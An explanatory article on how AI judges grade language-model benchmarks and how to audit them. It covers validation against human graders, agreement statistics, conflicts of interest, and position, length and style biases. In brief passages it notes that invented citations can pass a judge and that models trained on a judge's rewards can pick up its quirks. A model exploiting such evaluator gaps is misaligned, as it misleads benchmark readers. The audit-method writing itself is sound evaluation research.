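# Who Should Audit AI Judges in Model Evaluation

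## What an AI judge is and who depends on its verdicts

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of other language models. It follows a prompt and usually a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for a good answer. A small program then converts its reply into a score. The term covers the model, prompt, rubric and program together, because changing any of them can change the grade. Researchers also call the method "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

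AI judges became common after 2023, when chatbots had begun to write essays, advice and summaries that no simple program could mark. People can mark such work, but they are slow and expensive. The verdicts of AI judges now feed benchmark scores, public rankings and the training of new models. Some of the companies that compete in those rankings also make the judges, so it matters who checks them.

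### From an answer to a published score

GDP.pdf, a test devised by the company Surge AI, measures how well models work with long professional documents. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version and describes the procedure in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Suppose one of the hundred tasks supplies a commercial lease and asks how the tenant can leave early.

The model under test writes a few paragraphs. Two good answers may differ in nearly every word, so answers are marked against a rubric. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria, about thirteen per task. One for the lease might require the answer to state that the tenant must give 90 days' notice. For each criterion, the firm's code fills in a separate prompt with the task, the answer and that criterion, and sends it to the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The prompt omits the competing model's name, which guards against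 favouritism. It also omits the lease, so if the rubric's writer misread the notice period, the judge will probably fail the answers that got it right.

The wording of the prompt also determines what a score measures. In AA-Briefcase, a test built around multi-week office projects, the judges cannot open the cited sources. Artificial Analysis therefore instructs them to assess citations by whether they are present, specific and well formed, so an invented citation that meets those criteria could pass.

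The judge's reply is text, often a short explanation with a pass or a fail. A program called a parser extracts the verdict from the reply, but sometimes it can't. In an early test of three judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 replied in the wrong format in up to 3.8% of cases, and GPT-4 in none. When no verdict can be extracted, the operator must ask again, drop the item or count it as a failure. Artificial Analysis accepts the grading of a GDP.pdf task only when every criterion has a verdict.

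On the headline measure, an attempt succeeds only if it meets every criterion. A lease answer that meets twelve of thirteen criteria therefore scores zero, though it scores 92% on a secondary measure that averages the criteria. The strict rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge were right 98% of the time on each criterion, and its errors were independent, a flawless answer to a thirteen-criterion task would still fail nearly one time in four. Each model attempts each task five times, so a single attempt counts for a fifth of a percentage point, and GDP.pdf makes up 5% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Surge AI scores the same tasks with a different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and supplies the documents in a different form. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

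### Grading one answer, comparing two, or using a reference

GDP.pdf uses single-answer grading, in which the judge marks one answer at a time. The mark may be a pass or fail or a number out of ten. The amount of grading grows only in proportion to the number of answers. Zheng and colleagues warned that this format may miss fine differences between two good answers, and that the marks may shift when the operator changes the judge model.

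In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Ten models make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so operators usually run only a sample of the possible comparisons. For GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Artificial Analysis first spreads the comparisons evenly and then concentrates on models with similar ratings. It converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. These ratings are relative, so if a judge ranks ten bad answers perfectly, the ratings won't show that all ten are bad. The judge's verdict can also depend on which answer appears first.

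Reference-guided grading gives the judge a model answer to compare against. Artificial Analysis uses it for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult exam questions, and for AA-Omniscience, where the judge labels each reply correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Zheng and colleagues tested the method on mathematics questions. In 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the ordinary prompt and 3 times when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 had written the reference solutions itself before it received the answers to grade, so it could solve such problems but still misjudge a flawed solution when it had no reference.

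Operators also mix the formats. AA-Briefcase combines rubric checks and pairwise comparisons into one Elo rating. To include that rating in its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between zero and one. The test makes up 15% of the index, so within those limits a gain of 100 Elo points raises a model's index score by 0.75 points.

### Where the method came from

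Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score a text by the words and phrases it shares with a reference text. This is reasonable for translation, where a good output stays fairly close to the reference. It fails on a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, one of the questions Zheng and colleagues wrote, because two excellent posts might share almost no phrases.

Multiple-choice tests were easy to mark but missed much of what users valued in a chatbot. When Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 selected conversations, its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Its score on their own test, MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of ten. Their explanation was that the conversations had taught the model "a style preferred by GPT-4", and approximately by people. The central question about any judge is how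 closely its preferences match people's.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" measured how often GPT-4 agrees with human graders. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to MT-Bench's 80 two-part questions. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 81% of the time. Guessing would yield 50%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, and guessing would yield 33%. Agreement ranged from about 70% when the two models were close in quality to almost 100% when they were far apart. Models at the top of a leaderboard are usually close, so the 70% figure is the better guide there.

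The same group launched Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question, vote for the better reply and then learn the models' names. On votes from that site, again excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 87% of the time. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports lower agreement for a newer judge, GPT-4.1, which picked the same winner as the human voter in 2,298 battles and the opposite one in 1,102, or 68% agreement. It called a tie in only 4.25% of single-turn cases. Because the two studies used different battles, the drop doesn't show that judges got worse, but it is a reason not to rely on the 2023 figure for other sets of answers.

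Chatbot Arena's ranking needs no AI judge. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023), a post by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, listed an Elo rating from 42,000 human votes beside an MT-Bench score from GPT-4's grades. The Elo rating reflects what visitors to one website liked, on whatever they chose to ask, while the MT-Bench score reflects how one model, under one prompt, graded answers to a fixed list of questions. An auditor of a vote-based leaderboard would look at who votes and which models the site shows them, and critics have disputed how fairly Chatbot Arena treats the companies it ranks. On a judge-scored leaderboard, the auditor has to examine the grading itself.

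### What judges grade in 2026

The Intelligence Index now combines nine tests, five of which rely wholly or partly on an AI judge and make up 60% of the weight. Programs mark most of the others, for instance by running tests on a model's finished work. A coding benchmark may need both methods. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept a change, so it combines automatic tests with a rubric and a judge. Developers and enterprise buyers watch Artificial Analysis's rankings closely, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

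Safety testing is another common use. The judge reads a model's reply to, say, a request for help with a crime, and decides whether the reply is harmful. In *LLJ Cards*, a set of guidelines for designing and reporting on judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) treat safety as one of three representative uses, along with summarisation and data labelling. They object that safety evaluations often reduce a complicated social idea of harm to a yes or no.

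Developers also use judges in training. A model writes an answer, the judge grades it against a rubric, and the training procedure uses the grade as a reward, pushing the model towards answers that score well. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, lists recent work of this kind on open-ended reasoning and emotional support. Training this way can pass a judge's quirks on to the model. If a benchmark operator later picks the same judge, the benchmark may reward those quirks again.

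### Five roles, and one company in several of them

The developer of a ranked model wants a good score. The judge's maker trained the model that does the grading. The benchmark operator chooses the questions and the judge, runs the test and publishes the scores. An auditor examines the judge and how the operator uses it. The reader, perhaps a hospital buying software or an engineer choosing a model, acts on the result. A benchmark can run without an auditor, and one company can fill many of the other roles.

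OpenAI uses an AI judge to grade HealthBench Professional, its test of clinical tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, in OpenAI's published results, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside the company's own clinical product and 48.1 alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a competing diagnostic system, identifies the judge as GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore developed the test, the judge and the two leading entries, and the judge graded answers from its own underlying model. OpenAI also has a product to promote, and its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports gains for a newer model on a group of evaluations that includes this one.

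None of this proves the scores wrong. OpenAI released the benchmark and its data openly, and it points to outside evaluations, such as Stanford's MedHELM, in which its models also lead. The clinical product's 15-point lead over physicians is large, but the 1.1-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is much less secure, since *MDIA* gives a margin of ±2.3 points for one of its own scores on the same 525 cases.

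The choice of judge can move a score by more than that. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on clinical language models, compares GPT-4.1, the judge OpenAI used for the older HealthBench, with Google's Gemma-4-31B on the same test. With Gemma as judge, the model gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points higher on the full test and 11.6 higher on its Hard portion, but 6.4 lower on its Consensus portion. The judge may not account for the whole difference, because the paper compares a new run with OpenAI's published figures. A judge equally lenient to every model would also leave the ranking unchanged.

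Artificial Analysis also runs HealthBench Professional with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Artificial Analysis is an outside operator, but the judge still comes from OpenAI, whose models are in the ranking. Using a judge from a company outside the ranking would remove that overlap, but it would make the scores hard to compare with the ones OpenAI published.

### Validation, audit, certification and accreditation

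People use these four words loosely, and a reader who confuses them can easily credit a judge with more scrutiny than it has had.

Validation means testing a judge against a trusted reference, usually human verdicts, and anyone can do it, including the judge's operator. *MeditronFO* tested its judge on 29,511 judgements about health conversations, each labelled by two to five physicians. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026), an operator, replaced three older judges with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it selected for "strong agreement with human judgment" in its own validation. The announcement gives no figure for that agreement.

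An audit checks the judge and how it is used against stated criteria, and reports a finding. Validation is usually part of the evidence, but an auditor also has to check whether the operator runs the same model version and prompt that it validated, on the same kind of answers, and how it handles unreadable verdicts. In the August change, for example, most models moved by less than a point on the index and one rose by 2.7, but the same update also revised one of the benchmarks. An auditor would need scores with only the judge changed to learn how much the new judge contributed.

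Certification is a formal statement that a particular judge meets a standard for a stated use, such as grading English-language clinical conversations with a named model version, prompt and rubric. It would not automatically extend to legal memos or to the next version of the model. Accreditation is a formal statement that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent enough to do the work. An accredited auditor may still conclude that a judge is unfit for use.

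## Checking a judge against human verdicts

To validate an AI judge, people grade a sample of the answers it graded, and an auditor compares the two sets of verdicts. Some official guidance on AI evaluation requires this. Many shortcuts make the judge look better than it is, so the details of the procedure matter.

### Drawing and grading the sample

The sample should come from the answers that the benchmark actually collects, including answers from current models, because last year's models made different mistakes. A purely random draw can miss whole areas of a test, so it is safer to divide the answers by task, difficulty and the model that wrote them, then draw at random within each group. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) chose 235 school essays this way for *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They spread the draw across assignments, school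 years and demographic groups.

If nine in ten answers are good, a sample of 200 will contain only about 20 bad ones, which is too few to measure how well the judge catches them. The auditor can sample more answers from hard tasks or weak models, then weight the results to match the real mix of tasks and models. Sampling only answers the judge failed won't work, because it leaves out every bad answer the judge passed.

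MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had an extreme version of this problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that monitor the company's products for rare failures. The team built a set of synthetic egregious failures to confirm that the judges still caught the worst cases, and the final versions of all 21 caught every one. Subtler failures are presumably harder to catch.

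At least two people, and preferably three or more, should grade each answer. They use the judge's rubric but don't see the judge's verdict, the model's name, or one another's grades. But they may need more material than the judge receives. In the lease example, only graders who can read the lease will notice if the rubric gives the wrong notice period.

The graders also have to know the subject. In the RAND study, three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded 48 answers about laboratory techniques. Their scores differed from the score given by doctoral-level biologists by an average of 19% of the scale, compared with 12% for GPT-4.1 using the same rubric. Much of that gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for differences between individual graders. Even so, an auditor who relied on the assistants would have checked the judge against people no more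 accurate than the judge.

Before comparing the judge with human graders, the auditor measures how much the graders agree with one another. Low agreement may mean that the rubric is vague, that some graders lack the necessary knowledge, or that the question has no single answer. The graders can then settle on a reference verdict for each answer by majority vote or discussion, but the auditor should keep the original grades because they show which verdicts were close.

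The comparison also needs outputs that the developer didn't use to build the judge. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, part of a Google course, tells developers to label good and bad outputs, revise the judge's prompt until its verdicts consistently match the human ones, and then test it on new inputs. Agreement on the first set proves little, because the developer has adjusted the prompt to produce it. The course also recommends pass or fail labels rather than marks out of ten, since models and people tend to bunch their marks in the middle or inflate them.

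### Raw agreement, kappa and two kinds of error

Suppose people and a judge each grade the same 1,000 answers. People pass 900 and fail 100. The judge passes 870 of the 900 and 70 of the 100.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 870 | 70 | 940 |
| Judge fails | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match:

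Raw agreement = (870 + 30) / 1,000 = 90%

A program that passed every answer without reading it would also score 90% here. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

Kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side passes an answer. People pass 90% of answers and the judge passes 94%. Two graders working independently at those rates would both pass an answer 84.6% of the time (0.90 × 0.94) and both fail it 0.6% of the time (0.10 × 0.06), so they would agree 85.2% of the time by chance.

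Kappa = (0.900 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) = 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the pass-everything program would get, means agreement no better than chance. So 0.32 is a warning, but the auditor needs sensitivity and specificity to find out what is wrong. The judge passes 870 of the 900 good answers, a sensitivity of 97%, but fails only 30 of the 100 bad ones, a specificity of 30%. With only 100 bad answers in the sample, the specificity has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

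Low specificity narrows the gaps between scores on a leaderboard. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and another 80%. If the judge makes errors at the same rates for both, it will pass about 95% of the first model's answers and 91% of the second's, so a real gap of 15 points shrinks to four. The same human sample can help correct these scores if it contains enough bad answers.

Real judges can be this lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models that checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high school students. The judges correctly identified more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

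*Judging the Judges* (2024) measures leniency by how often a judge reaches the right verdict on the merits and how often it marks the answer correct the rest of the time. For Llama 2 70B, an older open model, the estimates were 0.66 and 0.99, so it almost always passed the answer when it did not reach the right verdict on the merits. The estimates for the judge in the worked example are 0.27 and 0.95.

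A judge can also be too strict. Russell reports that only 0.6% of the judges' flags at MagicSchool were right at first, so analysts had to look through more than 150 flags to find one real failure. Softer rubrics, a different choice of judge models and a rule that repeated runs must all agree on a failure raised the share of correct flags to 49%.

Kappa and raw agreement both depend on the proportion of bad answers. If half the answers in the example had been bad, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would have had a raw agreement of 63% and a kappa of 0.27. Two validation reports with different proportions can't be compared on those figures alone, which is a good reason to publish the four counts in the table.

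The auditor then builds the same table for each kind of task and each level of difficulty. A judge may do well on summaries and badly on mathematics, and an average will hide this if most of the sample is summaries. Difficulty matters too, since GPT-4 agreed with people much less often on MT-Bench when the two models were close in quality. A table for each ranked model is also useful, because a judge that accepts one developer's mistakes more often than another's will distort the ranking.

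### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judge models from nine providers on three public benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human preferences. JudgeBench supplied 350 items in areas such as mathematics and coding, with labels for which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

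On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people ran from 79% to 85%, while kappa ran from 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but that can explain only part of it. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 84.9%. The paper estimates chance agreement at about one-third, which would give a kappa of 0.77, but it reports 0.51. Much of the difference probably arises because the raw figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie. A reported agreement of 85% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which items the operator dropped and how much agreement chance would produce.

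The choice of benchmark affected the results more than the choice of statistic. On JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top two on all three benchmarks. Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench scores are too close for the rankings to mean much, but the JudgeBench differences are large. A judge that predicts which answer people will like may still be poor at telling a right answer from a wrong one.

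The study also tested whether judges give the same verdicts on repeated runs. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of those tested, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the worst position bias of all 21 judges. Although it saw every pair in both orders, one position's win rate was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Its verdicts were stable partly because it kept favoring the same position. Length bias was very small in every judge, at least under the single prompt the researchers used.

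Norman and colleagues turn these results into a minimum procedure. The tester reports kappa alongside raw agreement, shows the judge each pair in both orders, repeats the test at least three times, and uses at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness. If a judge is highly repeatable, the tester checks its position bias before calling it reliable.

This is a reasonable minimum, but an operator could meet it using only public benchmarks, without collecting any human grades on its own test. That would be a serious omission, given how much the judges' results changed between benchmarks. The study also covered only English text, and the researchers switched off or restricted reasoning in the models that use it, so they didn't test those judges with reasoning fully on.

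### Testing the judge as the operator runs it

The RAND report shows how much the set-up around a model can matter. Dev and colleagues compared five ways of building an automated grader:

- **Single rubric:** one prompt contains the whole rubric.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the grader checks one required item at a time, and a program adds up the results.
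- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for the wording that gives the smallest error on synthetic examples.

The researchers tried these methods with five models on four sets of expert-graded work: school essays, biology answers, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and chatbot replies to harmful requests. They measured the average distance between the automated and expert grades as a share of the scale. The errors for GPT-4.1 are below, with a dash where the researchers didn't apply a method to a set.

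| Method | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.1% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 43.6% |
| List of items | – | 14.4% | 8.6% | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6% | – | – | 23.5% |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2% | 12.2% | 18.8% | 46.9% |

The single rubric was usually best or close to best, and the report recommends it as the default. The researchers suspect that prompt optimisation fitted the synthetic examples too closely. One exception was the biology answers, where checking one item at a time cut the error of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 26.3% to 15.5%. The ranking of methods may not hold for current judges, because all five models are now old, four came from OpenAI, and none was a reasoning model.

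The last column matters most to an auditor. The same model, grading the same replies, had an error of about 10% under one method and 47% under another. A claim that GPT-4.1 "agrees with experts" means little unless it specifies the prompt and the rubric, and an operator who rewrites either one needs to compare the judge with human verdicts again.

The length of the rubric can also change the verdict. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested judges on a rule alone and then on the same rule within a larger set. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the whole rulebook. Such inconsistencies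 almost always made the judge more lenient with the larger set, and in every model tested they grew with the number of rules. If an operator's judge applies forty rules in one prompt, an auditor who tests them one at a time will probably overestimate how strict it is.

### Google's advice, and whether other models can replace people

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes advice on auditing AI judges that Google published in October 2026. Google advises teams to first run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much the score varies. Large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric. Teams should then compare the judge with human experts, using measures that correct for chance, because a lenient judge will look accurate on a test set made up mostly of valid answers. This is the problem in the worked example.

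The third part is to use several judges. Google suggests running at least two models on the same output to see where they disagree. It also suggests giving each criterion to a separate evaluator, so that polished writing doesn't raise the mark for accuracy. That reasoning is plausible, but the RAND results are a reason to test any such split before adopting it, because GPT-4.1 did worse with a list of items than with a single rubric on both sets where the researchers tried it.

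A more basic weakness of comparing two models is that they may agree because both are lenient. *Beyond Consensus* found that even an ensemble that gave more weight to negative votes was limited because the individual models rarely spotted invalid feedback.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined whether models could replace human judges in checking a benchmark. One of its tests used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is meant to be grammatical. A panel of models flagged 1.7% of the pairs, although 5.5% had the kind of fault it was supposed to find. The models nearly always agreed with the benchmark's intended labels, so they detected few of the faults. Six of the seven AI validators did worse than a single human judge on F1, a measure that combines finding faults with avoiding false alarms.

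According to Lagonsin, Google says that comparing models can help teams spot deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. Such comparisons are reasonable between audits, but they can't establish that the judges were right to begin with.

### When people disagree

So far we have assumed that the human verdict is correct, but people often disagree with one another, as the MT-Bench graders did about one time in five. Failing a judge for disagreeing with people at about the same rate would be odd.

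*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test of whether a judge could stand in for one of the human graders. At least three people grade the same sample. The tester sets one of them aside, checks for each answer whether the judge's grade or that person's is closer to the remaining graders' grades, and then repeats this for each person.

Suppose the judge does at least as well as grader A on 88% of the answers, and grader A does at least as well as the judge on 92%. The figures add up to more than 100% because ties count for both sides. The judge is slightly behind, but the test includes an allowance for its being cheaper and faster than a person. With an allowance of 10 points, the judge beats grader A if its 88% is reliably above 82%, which is grader A's 92% minus the allowance. The judge passes the test if it beats at least half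 of the graders.

The size of the allowance is a matter of judgement, so the auditor should fix it before seeing the results. Careless graders make the test easier to pass. If nearly all the answers are good, a judge that passes everything may also do well, because it will usually agree with the majority, so the auditor still needs to report specificity.

A test that takes a single verdict from each grader may miss some of what the grader thinks. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which one person can reasonably defend more than one rating. An insult between friends might be toxic or harmless, depending on how the grader reads the instructions. If the form allows only one choice, people and models may choose differently even when they see the item the same way.

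Suppose 40% of graders think a comment is definitely toxic, 30% think it is definitely not, and 30% think either label is reasonable, but all of them must pick one label. If the undecided graders all choose "not toxic", the comment gets that label by 60% to 40%. If they all choose "toxic", it gets the opposite label by 70% to 30%, although nobody's opinion has changed. A judge with the same mix of views could therefore count as wrong because it settles doubtful cases the other way. Guerdan and colleagues prove that evaluators can't recover the graders' underlying views from these forced choices alone unless the instructions tell graders what to do with such cases.

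They propose replacing the single label with a "response set", every rating that a grader considers reasonable. In the example, 70% of graders accept "toxic" and 60% accept "not toxic". The shares add up to more than 100% because some graders accept both. The judge answers the same question over repeated runs, and the tester compares its shares with the human ones. If the judge's shares were 80% and 50%, each would be off by 0.1, and the sum of the squared differences would be 0.02, where a lower figure means a closer match. The user of the judge can then decide how to treat doubtful cases. A children's site might remove a comment if even a third of graders would accept "toxic", while a political forum might require a much larger share.

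The difference can change which judge looks best. The researchers tested eight models on 11 rating tasks, and in the toxicity task Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice while Mistral Small ranked seventh. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best of the eight, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse at matching human decisions. But the human response sets were partly simulated. The existing data contained only forced choices, so the researchers estimated which answers people would have accepted under a range of assumptions, and used the models' own behaviour to set that range. The result shows that forced choice can be badly misleading, but not how often this happens in practice.

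The simplest remedy is a rubric that includes a "maybe" option or specifies which rating to choose when two are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, graders can supply response sets, which list every rating they consider reasonable, though these take more thought and may cost more to collect. An operator that already has a large set of forced choices can ask people to regrade a small part of it in both formats. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with full information. If only forced choices are available, the tester should compare the distribution of human verdicts with the distribution of the judge's, instead of reducing each to a majority label.

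Many criteria don't need any of this because they have one correct verdict. One example is whether an answer states that the tenant must give 90 days' notice, where a grader who gets it wrong has made a mistake. But two careful graders may differ on whether the answer explains the lease clearly, or one grader may see a case for both verdicts.

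## Testing a judge for bias

A judge's random mistakes make a ranking less precise, while its biases move particular models up or down. High average agreement with people can hide a bias. To test for one, a tester changes a single feature of an answer while keeping its quality the same, and counts how often the verdict changes as a result.

Sadman Kabir Soumik, an independent researcher, did this with five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its title with the 2024 paper on leniency. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Soumik built 375 pairs of answers, most of them so alike in quality that a fair judge should call a tie, and scored each bias from −1 to 1:

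Bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer with the feature − share in which it picks the other answer

If a judge picks the formatted answer in 40 of 50 pairs, picks the plain one in 5 and calls 5 ties, its style bias is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The tests ran between April and June 2025, and all five models now have successors, so the scores are more useful as a guide to testing than as a description of current judges.

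### Position

The tester shows the judge two answers, swaps their order and asks again. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes. Position bias is the distance between the first slot's win rate and 50%. A judge can have a high flip rate and no position bias. Suppose it flips on 20 pairs out of 100, picking whichever answer comes first in ten of them and whichever comes second in the other ten. The first slot still wins half the time, so position bias is zero even though the flip rate is 20%.

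The order of the options often affected early judges' choices. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked three models to choose between two summaries of a news article. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

Position bias now varies widely between judges, even within a model family. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a bias of 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had predicted that three newer reasoning models would stay below 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 8.3 points and DeepSeek V3.2 had 9.4.

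Soumik, by contrast, found almost no position bias in any of the five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no score above 0.04. This is probably because Soumik used 50 pairs of identical answers, which are easy to call a tie. Real answers differ, and their order can decide the verdict when they are close in quality. The study's results on real answers support this explanation. GPT-4o called 14 ties when it judged 400 MT-Bench pairs in one order. When it judged them in both orders and Soumik counted conflicting verdicts as ties, the total rose to 83. An auditor should therefore run the swap test on answers from the benchmark itself.

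The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. This doubles the amount of judging, and it can make the results less accurate on a test where one answer is always better, because every tie is then wrong.

### Length and style

Counting how often the longer answer wins is a poor test of length bias, because longer answers are often better. Soumik separated length from quality with two sets of pairs. The first set paired a short answer of about 64 words with a padded version of about 178 words that added elaboration but no new facts. The second paired a full answer of about 485 words with a copy cut to about 182, so the longer answer was better. A judge biased toward length will pick the longer answer in both sets, while one that evaluates content will pick it only when the shorter version has lost something.

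The style test compared a markdown version of each text, with headings, bullet points and bold type, to a plain prose version of the same content. The formatted version originally always came first, so a preference for formatting would have been hard to distinguish from a preference for the first position. After reviewers raised the problem, Soumik added a copy of every pair in reverse order and averaged the results.

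| Judge | Style bias (+ favours formatting) | Length bias (+ favours longer answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Style bias was the largest overall, and the largest for every judge except Llama, whose length bias was slightly bigger. Length bias differed in direction. All five judges picked the full answer over the cut one at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise missing content, but three of them also rewarded padding. Claude's −0.12 amounts to a net six pairs out of 50. That is thin evidence that it dislikes length, though it clearly doesn't share Llama's liking for it. (One of the paper's summary claims still has all five judges preferring concise answers, which contradicts its own tables.)

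Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padded answers, but in 16 of the 50 pairs its "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, but the longer answer in them was the original, not the padded one.

Norman and colleagues' method would have shown no length bias in Llama 3.3 70B. Across MT-Bench, the correlation between the model's verdicts and the difference in answer length was 0.001. But the method uses ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in quality as well as length, and one effect may mask the other. An auditor who finds no correlation on ordinary answers should still test the judge on padded ones.

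A preference for formatting may not be a bias, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to use. The preference was strongest where formatting seems most likely to help. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude both scored +1.00, choosing the formatted version every time. On creative writing, Claude scored zero and GPT-4o preferred prose. To compare the judges with people, Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the pairs without knowing which version would come first. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. Four of the judges chose it much more often, in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while GPT-4o chose it in 53%. The comparison is limited because there were only two readers, one of them had designed the test, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs.

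Soumik recommends putting all answers into one format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting, although the study tested neither. Whether to do either depends on the benchmark's purpose. If users will see a model's tables and headings, removing them removes part of what the users get. The rubric should specify how much layout counts, if at all, so that the auditor can check that the judge gives it that weight.

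An operator can correct for length bias by adjusting the scores after judging, as the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 does. But an adjustment estimated for a judge like Llama would overcorrect the verdicts of one like GPT-4o, so the operator needs to re-estimate it whenever the judge changes.

### What the remedies changed

Soumik compared nine ways of running each judge: a plain prompt and eight remedies. The paper concentrates on four of the remedies. The others include panels of several models.

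- **Position swap:** the judge sees each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie.
- **Rubric:** the judge scores each answer on five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, as well as giving a verdict.
- **Step-by-step reasoning:** the judge writes out an analysis before its verdict.
- **Combined:** the judge does the rubric and the reasoning in one reply, for both orders.

Soumik measured success by agreement with reference verdicts on two public tests. The sample included 400 pairs of answers with human preferences from MT-Bench and 200 pairs from LLMBar in which one answer is clearly better but the other has some superficial appeal. The table leaves out the rubric on its own, which made no significant difference except to lower Llama's score on LLMBar.

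| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Swap | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
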